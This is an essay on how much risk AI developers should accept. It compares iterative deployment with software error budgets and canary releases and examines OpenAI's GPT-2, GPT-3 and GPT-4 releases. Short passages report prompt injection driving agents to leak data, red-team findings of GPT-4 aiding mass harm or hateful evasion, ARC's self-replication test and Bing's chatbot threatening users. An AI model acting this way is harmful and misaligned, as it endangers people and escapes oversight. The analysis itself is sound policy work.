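# How much risk AI developers should accept, and the case for iterative deployment

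## Ordinary software practice and harm that cannot be undone

Companies that build advanced AI must decide when to release each new system and how much danger to accept in doing so. People in the field have argued over those decisions since 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse and then released it in stages. OpenAI has since adopted *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and using what it learns from each one to make the next safer. Critics reply that this suits ordinary software, where a mistake may cause an hour of downtime, better than a technology that could do *irreversible harm*, which withdrawing or repairing the system cannot undo. The gravest such harm would be human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and the risk of either is called *existential risk*. Most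 of the argument concerns *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. By late 2026 some of the companies building them were calling for a slower pace.

Ordinary software is the natural comparison because its engineers have worked out in some detail how much failure to accept and why.

### How a software team handles risk

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping services running, explains why a team that runs a website does not try to make it perfectly reliable. Each improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the last, and a user whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. Past a certain point, extra reliability mostly delays new features. The team therefore picks a reliability target and treats it as a maximum as well as a minimum.

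The target is usually for availability, the share of time that the service works or the share of requests that it answers. In Google's *Availability Table*, a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Google's engineers call this allowance the *error budget*. While some of it remains, developers may release new versions. Once failures have used it up, releases stop and the engineers work on testing and resilience. Managers judge developers by how fast they ship and reliability engineers by how little breaks, so the two groups used to bargain over every launch. Now both can use the remaining budget to decide. Google adds that this works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch.

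Availability targets differ between services. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target for the site than for its business products, because YouTube was changing quickly and new features mattered more. Sometimes a company can choose a target by comparing the cost of an improvement with the revenue it would bring in. For a service that earns $1 million, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in about $900, so the improvement is worth making if it costs less than that. This calculation is unusually easy because the company that would pay for the improvement is also the one that would lose the revenue.

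The other half of the method is to release new versions gradually. Google's *Canarying Releases* attributes most of the company's incidents to changes its own engineers made to software or settings. The engineers keep each change small so that faults are easy to find and undo. After automated tests, they send a small share of real traffic to the new version while everyone else stays on the old one. This is called a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. If the new version produces more errors than the old one, the engineers withdraw it and restore the old one, which is called a *rollback*. They use real traffic because a test environment never matches the real one exactly, and some defects appear only when users encounter them. Canary releases are also common outside Google. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, CloudKitchens engineers Dauginis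 and Chen report that more than 80% of the company's service releases go out this way.

Releasing a new version to a small share of traffic first limits the damage a fault can do. Suppose a faulty version fails 20% of requests, and the team needs an hour to notice and reverse it. If everyone has the new version, the fault does as much damage as 12 minutes of total outage, more than a quarter of the month's 43-minute allowance. If only 5% of traffic has it, the overall error rate is 1%, and the team learns the same thing with damage equal to 36 seconds of outage.

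This practice is sensible only if failures are visible, bounded and reversible, and fall mostly on people who agreed to use the service. Engineers seldom need to spell out these conditions.

Faults can be hard to detect, even on a website. In Google's worked example, the canary's errors almost disappear in the overall total, and engineers see them clearly only when they plot each version separately. A canary run at a quiet hour won't reveal a defect that shows up only under heavy load, and no canary will reveal a fault that takes months to appear or that no one thought to measure.

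A canary release limits damage by exposing only a share of traffic to the change, but the limit holds only if the fault stays within that share. Google warns that a bad canary can also harm the control group when both depend on the same equipment.

Reversibility also has limits. arc42's *Canary deployment*, an entry in a guide to software quality, notes that a rollback moves traffic back immediately, but recovery also depends on what the new version has already written to shared data. Google's handbook compares two faults in an app that stores contacts: profile pictures sometimes fail to load, or the app shows one user's private contacts to somebody else. Engineers would fix the missing pictures promptly and leave the service running, but the handbook describes taking the whole service down as appropriate for the leak. So even in ordinary practice, engineers stop tolerating small failures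 when a rollback cannot repair the harm.

A person who sees an error page on a video site has consented to that risk to some extent, because they chose to go there and can leave. Google's business customers have contracts with penalties for missed targets. According to the handbook, the acceptable level of risk for a safety-critical system is usually part of the product's basic definition, whereas for Google's own services, engineers and product managers work it out together.

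A chatbot that gives a willing user a poor answer meets all four conditions reasonably well. AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with software tools, meet them less well. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a minor error early in an agent's work can cascade into high-impact actions, and that people often supervise agents only from time to time. According to the survey, if an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, a chatbot may produce misleading text, while an agent may run unauthorised code, leak data or do something irreversible in the outside world. The developer can replace the agent within minutes, but that does not undo the leak. None of the four conditions would hold for the harms that worry the critics most, such as an AI system escaping human control.

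### Estimates and tolerance

People who disagree about a release may disagree about how dangerous it is or about how much danger is acceptable. A *risk estimate* is how likely and how large someone believes a harm to be. *Risk tolerance* is how much estimated risk someone will accept for a given benefit. Suppose Ana and Ben both believe that a release carries a 1% chance of disaster, while Carla puts it at 0.01%. Ana and Carla would accept a chance of up to 0.1%, and Ben would accept up to 5%. Ana votes against the release, and Ben and Carla vote for it. Proof that the true chance is 1% would change Carla's vote but not Ben's. To change Ben's vote, Ana would have to argue about what the benefits are worth or about who would suffer the harm.

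The word "conservative" tends to hide this difference. Rob Bensinger's *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023; ML is machine learning) separates conservative predictions from conservative decisions. Predicting that a new technology will have modest effects sounds conservative, but staking the future on that prediction is not. Bensinger borrows an illustration from a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the safety of advanced AI. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is conservative to assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge is conservative to assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Both face the same uncertainty, and each leans towards the error that would do less damage in their own job.

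Bensinger complains that many machine-learning researchers forecast like the accountant when they face the engineer's decision. He cites a 2022 survey in which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from AI, such as human extinction, and he finds the field's calm hard to reconcile with that number. The number is shaky. Only 17% of the researchers contacted replied, and a commenter on the post suspected that worried people were likelier to take part. Another commenter doubted that the respondents meant 10%, since people who habitually expect modest effects ought to arrive at something far lower, and "10%" may have been a loose way of saying "less than half". If so, the field's real estimates are low and its tolerance of the risk is not strange. Bensinger answered that he wanted people who say one in ten to act as though they meant it. He was not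 asking anyone to hedge against one-in-a-thousand dangers, although designers of bridges and cars routinely do. His request seems fair even if the survey is unreliable, and it does not depend on his own view that disaster is very likely.

In *Trial Without Error*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) objected to adding extra caution to decisions, arguing that any risk assessment already weights the probability of each outcome by how awful it would be. Someone who finishes the assessment and then adds "let's be conservative" has counted the caution twice, and in Wildavsky's view is only protecting the policy they already preferred. This is a good objection to a safety margin that nobody can justify. But Bensinger describes people who left the awful outcome out of the assessment because it sounded too far-fetched, so the objection has less force against his point.

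### Two arguments for releasing quickly

People often conflate two arguments for releasing AI quickly. The *learning argument* is that release lowers total risk, because developers find faults in real use and fix them while systems are still weak enough for the faults to be minor. The *benefits argument* is that AI will do enough good to justify accepting more risk.

The learning argument claims that early release lowers risk. If it is correct, even a person who cares nothing for the benefits of AI should want early release. Its defenders have to show that releases expose problems testing would have missed, and that the repairs still work on the next, more capable model. The second requirement depends on *continuous progress*, in which AI advances in steps small enough for the lessons of one system to apply to its successor. *Discontinuous progress*, a jump too large for that, would make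 many of the lessons worthless just when developers needed them.

The benefits argument is about how much risk to tolerate, and it requires different evidence: how large the benefits are, how much of them people would lose by waiting, and whether the people who would benefit are also the ones who could be harmed. Since 2023, economists have tried to calculate how much catastrophic risk such benefits could justify. Any claim that AI developers should tolerate more risk than ordinary engineers do would have to rest on this argument, since under the learning argument everyone faces less risk.

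OpenAI's published case for iterative deployment is mainly the learning argument. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes deployment as an aid to safety and mentions its benefits as a further reason, but concedes that some future risks may be unacceptable even when weighed against those benefits.

Which argument someone makes matters in practice. If a release would add to total risk, only the benefits argument can still support it. If a few hundred outside testers would reveal as much as a hundred million users, the learning argument supports *staged release*, in which a developer first releases a system to few users, or in a weaker form, and widens access as evidence accumulates. It gives no reason to start with the general public. The need for consent also differs. A developer who is lowering everybody's risk can reasonably expect few objections, but one who is trading risk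 for benefit has to say whose tolerance counts. Google's $900 sum is no guide here, because people who never use a frontier model may be among those it harms.

### Trial and error, and trial without error

The learning argument is much older than modern AI. Wildavsky dated his letter to the magazine *American Scientist* 1 April 1979, a few days after a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. In it he stood by his recent article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". He wrote that opponents of nuclear power wanted to replace trial and error with a rule of "No trials without guarantees against error". He called that rule trial without error and thought it would stop nearly everything new, as it would have stopped the steam engine.

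His main reason is that safety comes from experience. The first models of any machine are rarely reliable, and they improve as users run into faults and engineers fix them. If no one builds a first generation, engineers have nothing to learn from when they design the second. Proving that no harm will occur also takes a great deal of money and effort, because every imagined harm must be ruled out. That leaves fewer resources for dealing with harms no one imagined. Wildavsky also insisted that choosing to do nothing harms people. If a country turns down a cheap source of energy, poor people pay more for the alternatives and end up poorer and less healthy.

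Wildavsky wanted societies to balance *anticipation*, which means preventing harm before it happens, with *resilience*, the capacity to recover from harm that nobody foresaw. People would guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous harms. According to the abstract of his later book *Searching for Safety*, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but held that resilience is usually the better strategy. One of his examples, as summarized by Contemporary Thinkers, concerns slightly toxic chemicals that have been in use for a long time. If a government bans them, manufacturers may switch to substitutes that people know much less about, and the public may end up worse off.

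Wildavsky thought resilience comes from variety, since a country with many sources of energy can lose one and carry on. In the 1979 letter, he wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry, but he saw little danger of that. This reservation applies more to AI than to nuclear power. If a few similar AI models came to do much of an economy's work, his reasoning would support limits on them.

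The main objection to trial and error is that some errors would leave nobody to learn from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, treats this as the defining difficulty of existential risks. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by living through many of them. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so Bostrom calls the approach of waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage "unworkable". His earliest man-made example is the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945. Some people involved had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk because people could act only on what they knew at the time. The test could not be run as a canary release, because there was no way to expose only a small part of the atmosphere to the risk.

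Bostrom's objection is decisive for an error that kills everyone, but it does not establish which errors in AI are of that sort, or whether smaller ones would come first. Bostrom observes that some catastrophes have milder forms, and that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the danger from large ones. He saw no such precedent for most of the serious existential risks. Whether small failures come first is perhaps the most important factual question between him and Wildavsky. If dangerous AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, and people notice, then trial and error on the small failures is a way to avoid the large ones, much as Wildavsky argues. If the first serious failure kills everyone, more trials only bring it closer.

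Those who fear the second possibility often appeal to the *precautionary principle*. Its usual form is that when an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, people should not delay preventing it because the science is uncertain. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to prove it safe. Bostrom endorses only a modest version, that people must act on their best current estimate of a risk even if it later turns out there was no danger. He thinks rules about the burden of proof easily become too simple.

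The principle's main weakness, which Wildavsky pressed, is that delay has risks too. For example, a Cato Institute review of *Searching for Safety* mentions the complaint that exhaustive testing holds up new medicines. If waiting may also do serious and irreversible harm, a strict reading of the principle forbids both release and delay, so it cannot guide the decision. Its defenders can answer that a developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to release. That answer is strong when waiting does little harm and everybody waits. It is weaker when a patient dies in the meantime, and weaker again if a less careful competitor uses the time to get ahead. Even so, human extinction would be a vastly greater harm than a patient's death, and it would also destroy every benefit that the faster pace was meant to bring. Neither speed nor caution is right by default, so someone has to compare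 how much harm each could do.

### An invented example with ten releases

Imagine a developer that plans ten releases, each more capable than the last, and suppose that the first carries a 0.1% chance of irreversible disaster. The figure is made up. What matters is how the chance changes from one release to the next. To find the total, multiply together the chances of getting through each release safely and subtract the result from one:

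total chance = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

where p₁ is the chance of disaster at the first release, p₂ at the second, and so on.

| How the chance changes | Chance at the tenth release | Total after five releases | Total after ten releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.1% | 0.5% | about 1% |
| Halves each time, through learning | 0.0002% | 0.19% | about 0.2% |
| Doubles each time, through growing capability | 51.2% | 3.1% | about 72% |

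If the chance of disaster halves with each release, the total risk never goes much above 0.2%, however many releases there are. If the chance stays constant, disaster becomes more likely than not after about 700 releases. If it doubles each time, nearly all of the risk comes from the last few releases, and a developer that stopped after five would face a total risk of about 3%.

In reality, learning and growing capability affect the risk at the same time. Suppose that growing capability on its own would double the chance of harm at every step. If the lessons of each release cut that chance by half, the two effects cancel and the total is 1% again. If the lessons cut it by three quarters, the chance halves each time and the total is 0.2%. A developer that releases nothing until the tenth system is ready, and has learned nothing along the way, faces a 51.2% risk at once. This is the strongest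 form of the learning argument, and it explains how someone very worried about AI could sincerely favour early release. But if the lessons are worthless, the ten releases carry a 72% risk, which is worse than the single late release, and stopping early is better than either. The comparison also changes if the developer can learn most of the same lessons in the laboratory or from a small group of testers.

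A record without catastrophe is weak evidence that releasing is safe, because it does little to show which row of the table applies. An observer who starts out thinking the three patterns equally likely should, after five releases without a disaster, lower the probability of the doubling pattern only from 33.3% to 32.7%. After eight such releases the probability is still about 28%, and under that pattern the ninth release carries a 26% chance of disaster and the tenth a 51% chance. Smaller failures are better evidence, provided that developers look for them, report them and can show that the repairs last into the next model. They help show whether learning outpaces the growth of the stakes, which is what advocates of speed and advocates of caution mostly disagree about.

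## 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

In 2019 OpenAI set out to collect this kind of evidence between releases of a single system. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a *language model*, or program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and it could often continue a short prompt coherently for a page. It also made mistakes, such as writing about fires burning under water, and it usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample.

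### What OpenAI feared and what it held back

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people might misuse a model like GPT-2: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. People were already doing all of this, and the worry was that GPT-2 would make it cheaper.

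AI researchers usually published the models they described so that others could check and build on them. OpenAI instead withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code, and released a version about a twelfth of the size. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. OpenAI could not withdraw the smaller model once it was published, because anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it, so it could only decide whether to release a larger one next.

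OpenAI staff had been trying out GPT-2 for months before the announcement. Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. In one, a senior OpenAI staff member described sitting in an airport and generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. The same person recalled warnings not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018.

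OpenAI had motives besides preventing misuse. The staff member described the decision as partly symbolic, arguing that progress was fast and that laboratories would not be ready when it mattered unless they changed their publishing habits while doing so still seemed "like a big joke". Google was close behind. In January 2019 its researchers had named "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use for a related system. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the normal way and wanted to shape the discussion first.

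### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release of four successively larger versions, all of which it had already trained.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small version while OpenAI held back the larger ones for fear of misuse |
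| May | 355 million | The risk of misuse was well below that of the largest version, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had found little sign of misuse, people had put the smaller versions to good use, and partners had reported their first results |
| November | 1.5 billion | The August reasons still held, readers found the text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and OpenAI wanted to complete a test case for other developers |

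While the public had only the smaller versions, OpenAI shared larger ones with selected outsiders and formed partnerships with Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Its standard agreement required partners to submit their papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. In May it published large samples of text from all four versions so other researchers could work on detecting machine-written text without having the models.

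### What the partners and OpenAI found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell research on whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles. For an early survey, a person selected the better articles. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72% of one group of readers judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the same post, which released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

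The second survey used stories that no human had selected. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, reports that the company generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions. Every story continued the first sentence of a real article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. For each version, 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Readers often explained away the errors they noticed. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that the author might not be human.

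The gap between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave the small increase as a reason to publish. This is a weak test because it compares each version only with the one already available. If each increase is small enough, every version passes, however large the total increase. The analysis that showed the bigger jump, from 355 million to 774 million parameters, was dated October 2019, two months after OpenAI had published the 774-million version.

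Terrorism researchers at Middlebury *fine-tuned* GPT-2 (trained it further) on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They generated about 50 passages from each resulting model, starting from the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". Analysis of vocabulary and topics showed that the passages mostly kept to the ideology their model was trained on, although one from the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to the subject of Islam. So an extremist group with some technical skill could have automated its propaganda. The researchers did not test whether the passages would persuade anyone.

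Machine-written text turned out to be hard to detect. A simple detector that OpenAI published in May was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version and 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. In August OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but the detector it had by November was right about 95% of the time. To see why that falls short, suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and that a detector is right about 95% of posts of each kind. It flags 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flags are wrong. At 99.9%, about one in eleven is wrong. Middlebury's researchers suggested a partial solution. The detector they tried missed most of the fine-tuned text but almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flags in a hundred posts from the same network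 would be grounds for suspicion.

The detection work also offers evidence on whether lessons from one system apply to the next. A detector that OpenAI trained on text from the smallest version was only about 79% accurate on text from the largest. One trained on the largest version's text was 96% accurate on that text and nearly 97% accurate on the smallest version's. Detectors transferred better from the largest version to the smallest than the reverse, even though both had the same design and were trained in the same way. OpenAI could build the better detector in time only because it already had the largest model.

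OpenAI also looked for people misusing GPT-2. It sorted possible offenders into three tiers: amateurs, people able to build a product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those that work for states. It watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some talk of misuse, which it blamed on the publicity around its own announcement, but this had declined by mid-May. The people talking seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI found a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had begun writing the code for a spam or phishing operation.

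This is reasonable evidence about the first two tiers, whose members tend to talk in public, but it reveals almost nothing about the third. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Much of what OpenAI learned did not depend on public release. Kreps and McCain tested the largest version before the public had it, and OpenAI built its detectors itself. Publishing the smaller versions mainly showed how people would use them, including to complete code, correct grammar and write poetry. That is useful to know, but for learning about the dangers, the episode supports access for selected researchers more than access for everyone.

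OpenAI also said that findings from a partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the largest one. But it didn't say how credible or hard to detect the model's text would have to be, or how much misuse would have to occur, for it to stop, so it had nothing like the error budget that halts releases at Google. It released the largest version even though two of the main findings were that extremists could fine-tune the model and that detectors were not good enough. In its report, OpenAI acknowledged that weighing harms against benefits before publication was difficult and called for better ways of doing it.

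### Objections from other researchers

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, reported that the reaction from academic language researchers was mostly hostile. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract attention. In tweets collected by the technology publisher Packt, Anima Anandkumar called the decision the "opposite of open", and Mark Riedl called it a "win-win-win for OpenAI", arguing that secrecy made the result look more impressive and stopped anyone from checking it.

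According to Shevlane, people easily take a warning like this for a boast because the powerful new abilities that make a model risky also earn a laboratory scientific credit. A laboratory that calls its model dangerous therefore implies that it has made a breakthrough. Many university researchers already thought that companies took too much credit. Shevlane's interviews suggest that the concern inside OpenAI was real, though the people he interviewed had an interest in saying so. A company can also be right about the danger even if it benefits from the publicity.

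The complaint about openness had more substance. Outside researchers believed they could help study the risks if they had the model, but OpenAI chose to limit its spread. The partnerships and published samples partly addressed this complaint, though OpenAI conceded that negotiating each agreement separately was too slow to work on a larger scale. The developers of GROVER, a similar system for generating fake news, argued that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself, which is a reason to publish it. But in OpenAI's experiments, a detector built on a different model, one not designed to write text, did better than a detector built on a version of GPT-2 of the same size.

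Other critics said that the delay was futile. An assistant professor at New York University was confident that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 in a month or two. OpenAI had already acknowledged that some groups could copy the model, but argued that a delay would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two researchers at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

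The critics were right that others could copy GPT-2, but several groups that could have published large models held back, including Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, and the developers of GROVER. By November OpenAI accepted that secrecy was no longer workable. Because others could replicate the model, delaying its release gave less protection, but the delay also hindered researchers less, since a determined researcher could find a similar model elsewhere.

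### Judging the delay afterwards

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, disagreed. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each stage, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Brundage accepted that, in hindsight, an immediate release would probably have been fine, but he said it would not have been responsible given the information available in 2019. He worried that OpenAI was now demanding overwhelming proof of danger before acting.

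Brundage was defending his own work, but the documents from 2019 largely support him. OpenAI did publish its findings as it went. The process differed from full iterative deployment because the lessons helped OpenAI decide when to publish each version, but the versions had all existed since February. The interviews in Shevlane's thesis complicate the argument over whether OpenAI's caution was proportionate. At least one senior staff member saw the decision partly as a rehearsal for later, more dangerous models, and expected it to look excessive. But the reason given was rapid progress, which does not require a belief in sudden jumps.

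Little misuse came to light, which is consistent with the caution having been needless, but also with its having been sensible given what OpenAI knew and having had little downside. Suppose one person in February 2019 put the chance of serious misuse after an immediate full release at 10%, and another put it at 1%. Suppose also that such a release would have done no serious harm. The first person gave that outcome a 90% probability and the second gave it 99%. An observer who initially thought both equally likely to be right should now favour the second by only 52% to 48%. After thirty separate warnings of this kind, none followed by serious harm, the observer should be about 95% confident in the second person. A single case like GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that a developer overestimates danger, though a long record of false alarms would be good evidence.

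Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about hindsight in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He adds that the purpose of releasing in stages is to test whether a model is harmless while its developer can still turn it off. This is a good reason to release in stages, but it does not quite apply to GPT-2, because OpenAI could not turn off the versions it had published.

People can also be right about a danger and wrong about when it will arrive. In a retrospective, Jack Clark, who worked on the release, compared this to trading, where someone may correctly foresee what a market will do and still have little chance of timing it (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

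Given what OpenAI knew in February 2019, the delay looks defensible. It lasted nine months, and people built useful products on the smaller versions in the meantime. It is harder to say what the delay would have achieved if the fears had been correct. It might have given people a warning, but it had not produced a defence. When it ended in November, no detector was accurate enough to rely on, OpenAI could not see what its most capable adversaries were doing, and other groups could train the model themselves.

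## 2020 to 2023: the case for learning from public use

GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI kept it on its own computers instead of letting people download it. From June 2020, selected developers and researchers could send it text and receive its replies through an *API*, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. OpenAI could now see what customers were doing, cut off those who broke its rules and, if necessary, withdraw the model, none of which it could do with GPT-2.

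### Controlled access to GPT-3

Would-be users of GPT-3 joined a waiting list. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says that once customers had access, the company reviewed what each meant to build, limited how much text they could generate and how quickly, and tried out doubtful uses with a few customers before allowing them more widely. Use still grew fast. By March 2021 more than 300 apps relied on GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, crediting better safeguards, including a free content filter. It could still review apps before they went live, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

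OpenAI had expected people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation and Codex, a related model that wrote computer code, for malicious software. It built its rules and its detection system around those fears. By March 2022 it had caught hundreds of people or groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some were producing spam for dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common.

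OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output as a safeguard, because past propaganda campaigns had employed people to write long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot study of long-form writing and found that the caps had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading material were the greater danger. Nobody had worked this out in advance, although the company had been researching propaganda since GPT-2.

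This is good evidence that developers learn things from real use that they would otherwise miss, but weaker evidence about which kinds of misuse were most common. Reading 4.5 billion words in a day would take 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours, so software had to do most of the monitoring, and it mainly finds what it was designed to detect. A competent propaganda group would also try to look like an ordinary customer. OpenAI published no misuse rates and asked in its post what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

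The waiting list was in place for 17 of the 21 months the post covers, and the study of long-form writing involved only a small number of customers. As with GPT-2, then, much of the learning came from limited access.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. It reached a million users in as little as five days, according to Bove's *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks capitalism’* (2023). The model behind it was closely related to ones that developers could already use through the API, but the release changed who could use such models and how quickly the number of users grew.

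By then OpenAI had trained a much more capable model, GPT-4, and was testing it. It released the model on 14 March 2023, more than six months after training ended. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this *pre-deployment evaluation*, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before anyone uses it for real work. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and law to try to make the model misbehave. They started with the areas that seemed riskiest. OpenAI added safeguards against the problems they found, and the experts tested the model again.

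An early version of GPT-4 had offered ideas for killing as many people as possible with one dollar. The released version refused, but it still failed on some other requests. When a tester asked for a hostile sentence about Jews that would get past Twitter's moderators, it wrote one. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI acknowledged that many risks remained and that its testers, who were mostly highly educated and had ties to English-speaking Western countries, would have missed some of them.

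OpenAI did not fully control when the public first used GPT-4. In February 2023 its partner Microsoft launched a chatbot in the Bing search engine, and the chatbot became notorious for threatening users. Microsoft confirmed in March that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. Some of the public had therefore been using a version of GPT-4 for about five weeks while OpenAI was still preparing its own release.

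Lessons from ChatGPT also helped to improve GPT-4, at least for ordinary errors, which is the kind of benefit iterative deployment is supposed to bring. Users flagged wrong answers, and OpenAI made these a main source of data for reducing GPT-4's factual errors. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5, the previous generation, to produce factual content and 82% less likely to comply with requests for forbidden material.

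Whether lessons from public use would carry over to dangerous abilities depends on how continuous progress is, and GPT-4 gave mixed evidence about that. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power and predicted very accurately how well GPT-4 would guess the next word in a body of computer code. But GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. On one reasoning task, larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Average performance improved smoothly while particular abilities changed abruptly, and a developer needs to know about those abilities to judge whether last year's safeguards will hold.

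### OpenAI's arguments and the replies

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the company's reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI added to the case in April with *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). The two posts make several arguments for releasing early, each based on a different premise.

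The most familiar argument for iterative deployment is that real use reveals misuse and faults that nobody foresaw. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and the experience with GPT-3 supports this. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, a competitor that develops the Claude models, has made a similar point. He said at a Council on Foreign Relations event, recorded in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that developers do not truly know what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people".

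Public use can reveal rare failures that testers miss. Suppose a model fails in a certain way once in 100,000 conversations. A thousand testers who hold ten conversations each have together only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, while a million users who hold one conversation each will see it about ten times. If the failure is an invented quotation, the developer learns about it with little harm done, but if it is a usable recipe for a biological weapon, ten people may now have the recipe. The argument for learning from public use therefore depends on faults doing little damage when they first appear. It gets weaker as models become more capable, even though rare faults remain hard to find in a laboratory.

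OpenAI also argued that society needs time to adapt. Altman expected powerful AI to make the world change much faster, and thought a gradual transition would let people understand the technology, adjust the economy and pass regulations "while the stakes are relatively low". This assumes enough time between releases for people to adapt somewhat. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), replied that a company that believed this would release one system, then wait until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft with Bing in February 2023 and was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

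An early release can also leave people less time to prepare for later systems if it speeds up their development. If releasing a model six months early brings a dangerous successor forward by three months, people have three more months between the two. If it brings the successor forward by a year, they have six months less. Alexander feared the second outcome. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would cut the time left for safety research from twenty years to eight, though Alexander thought they had probably overreacted.

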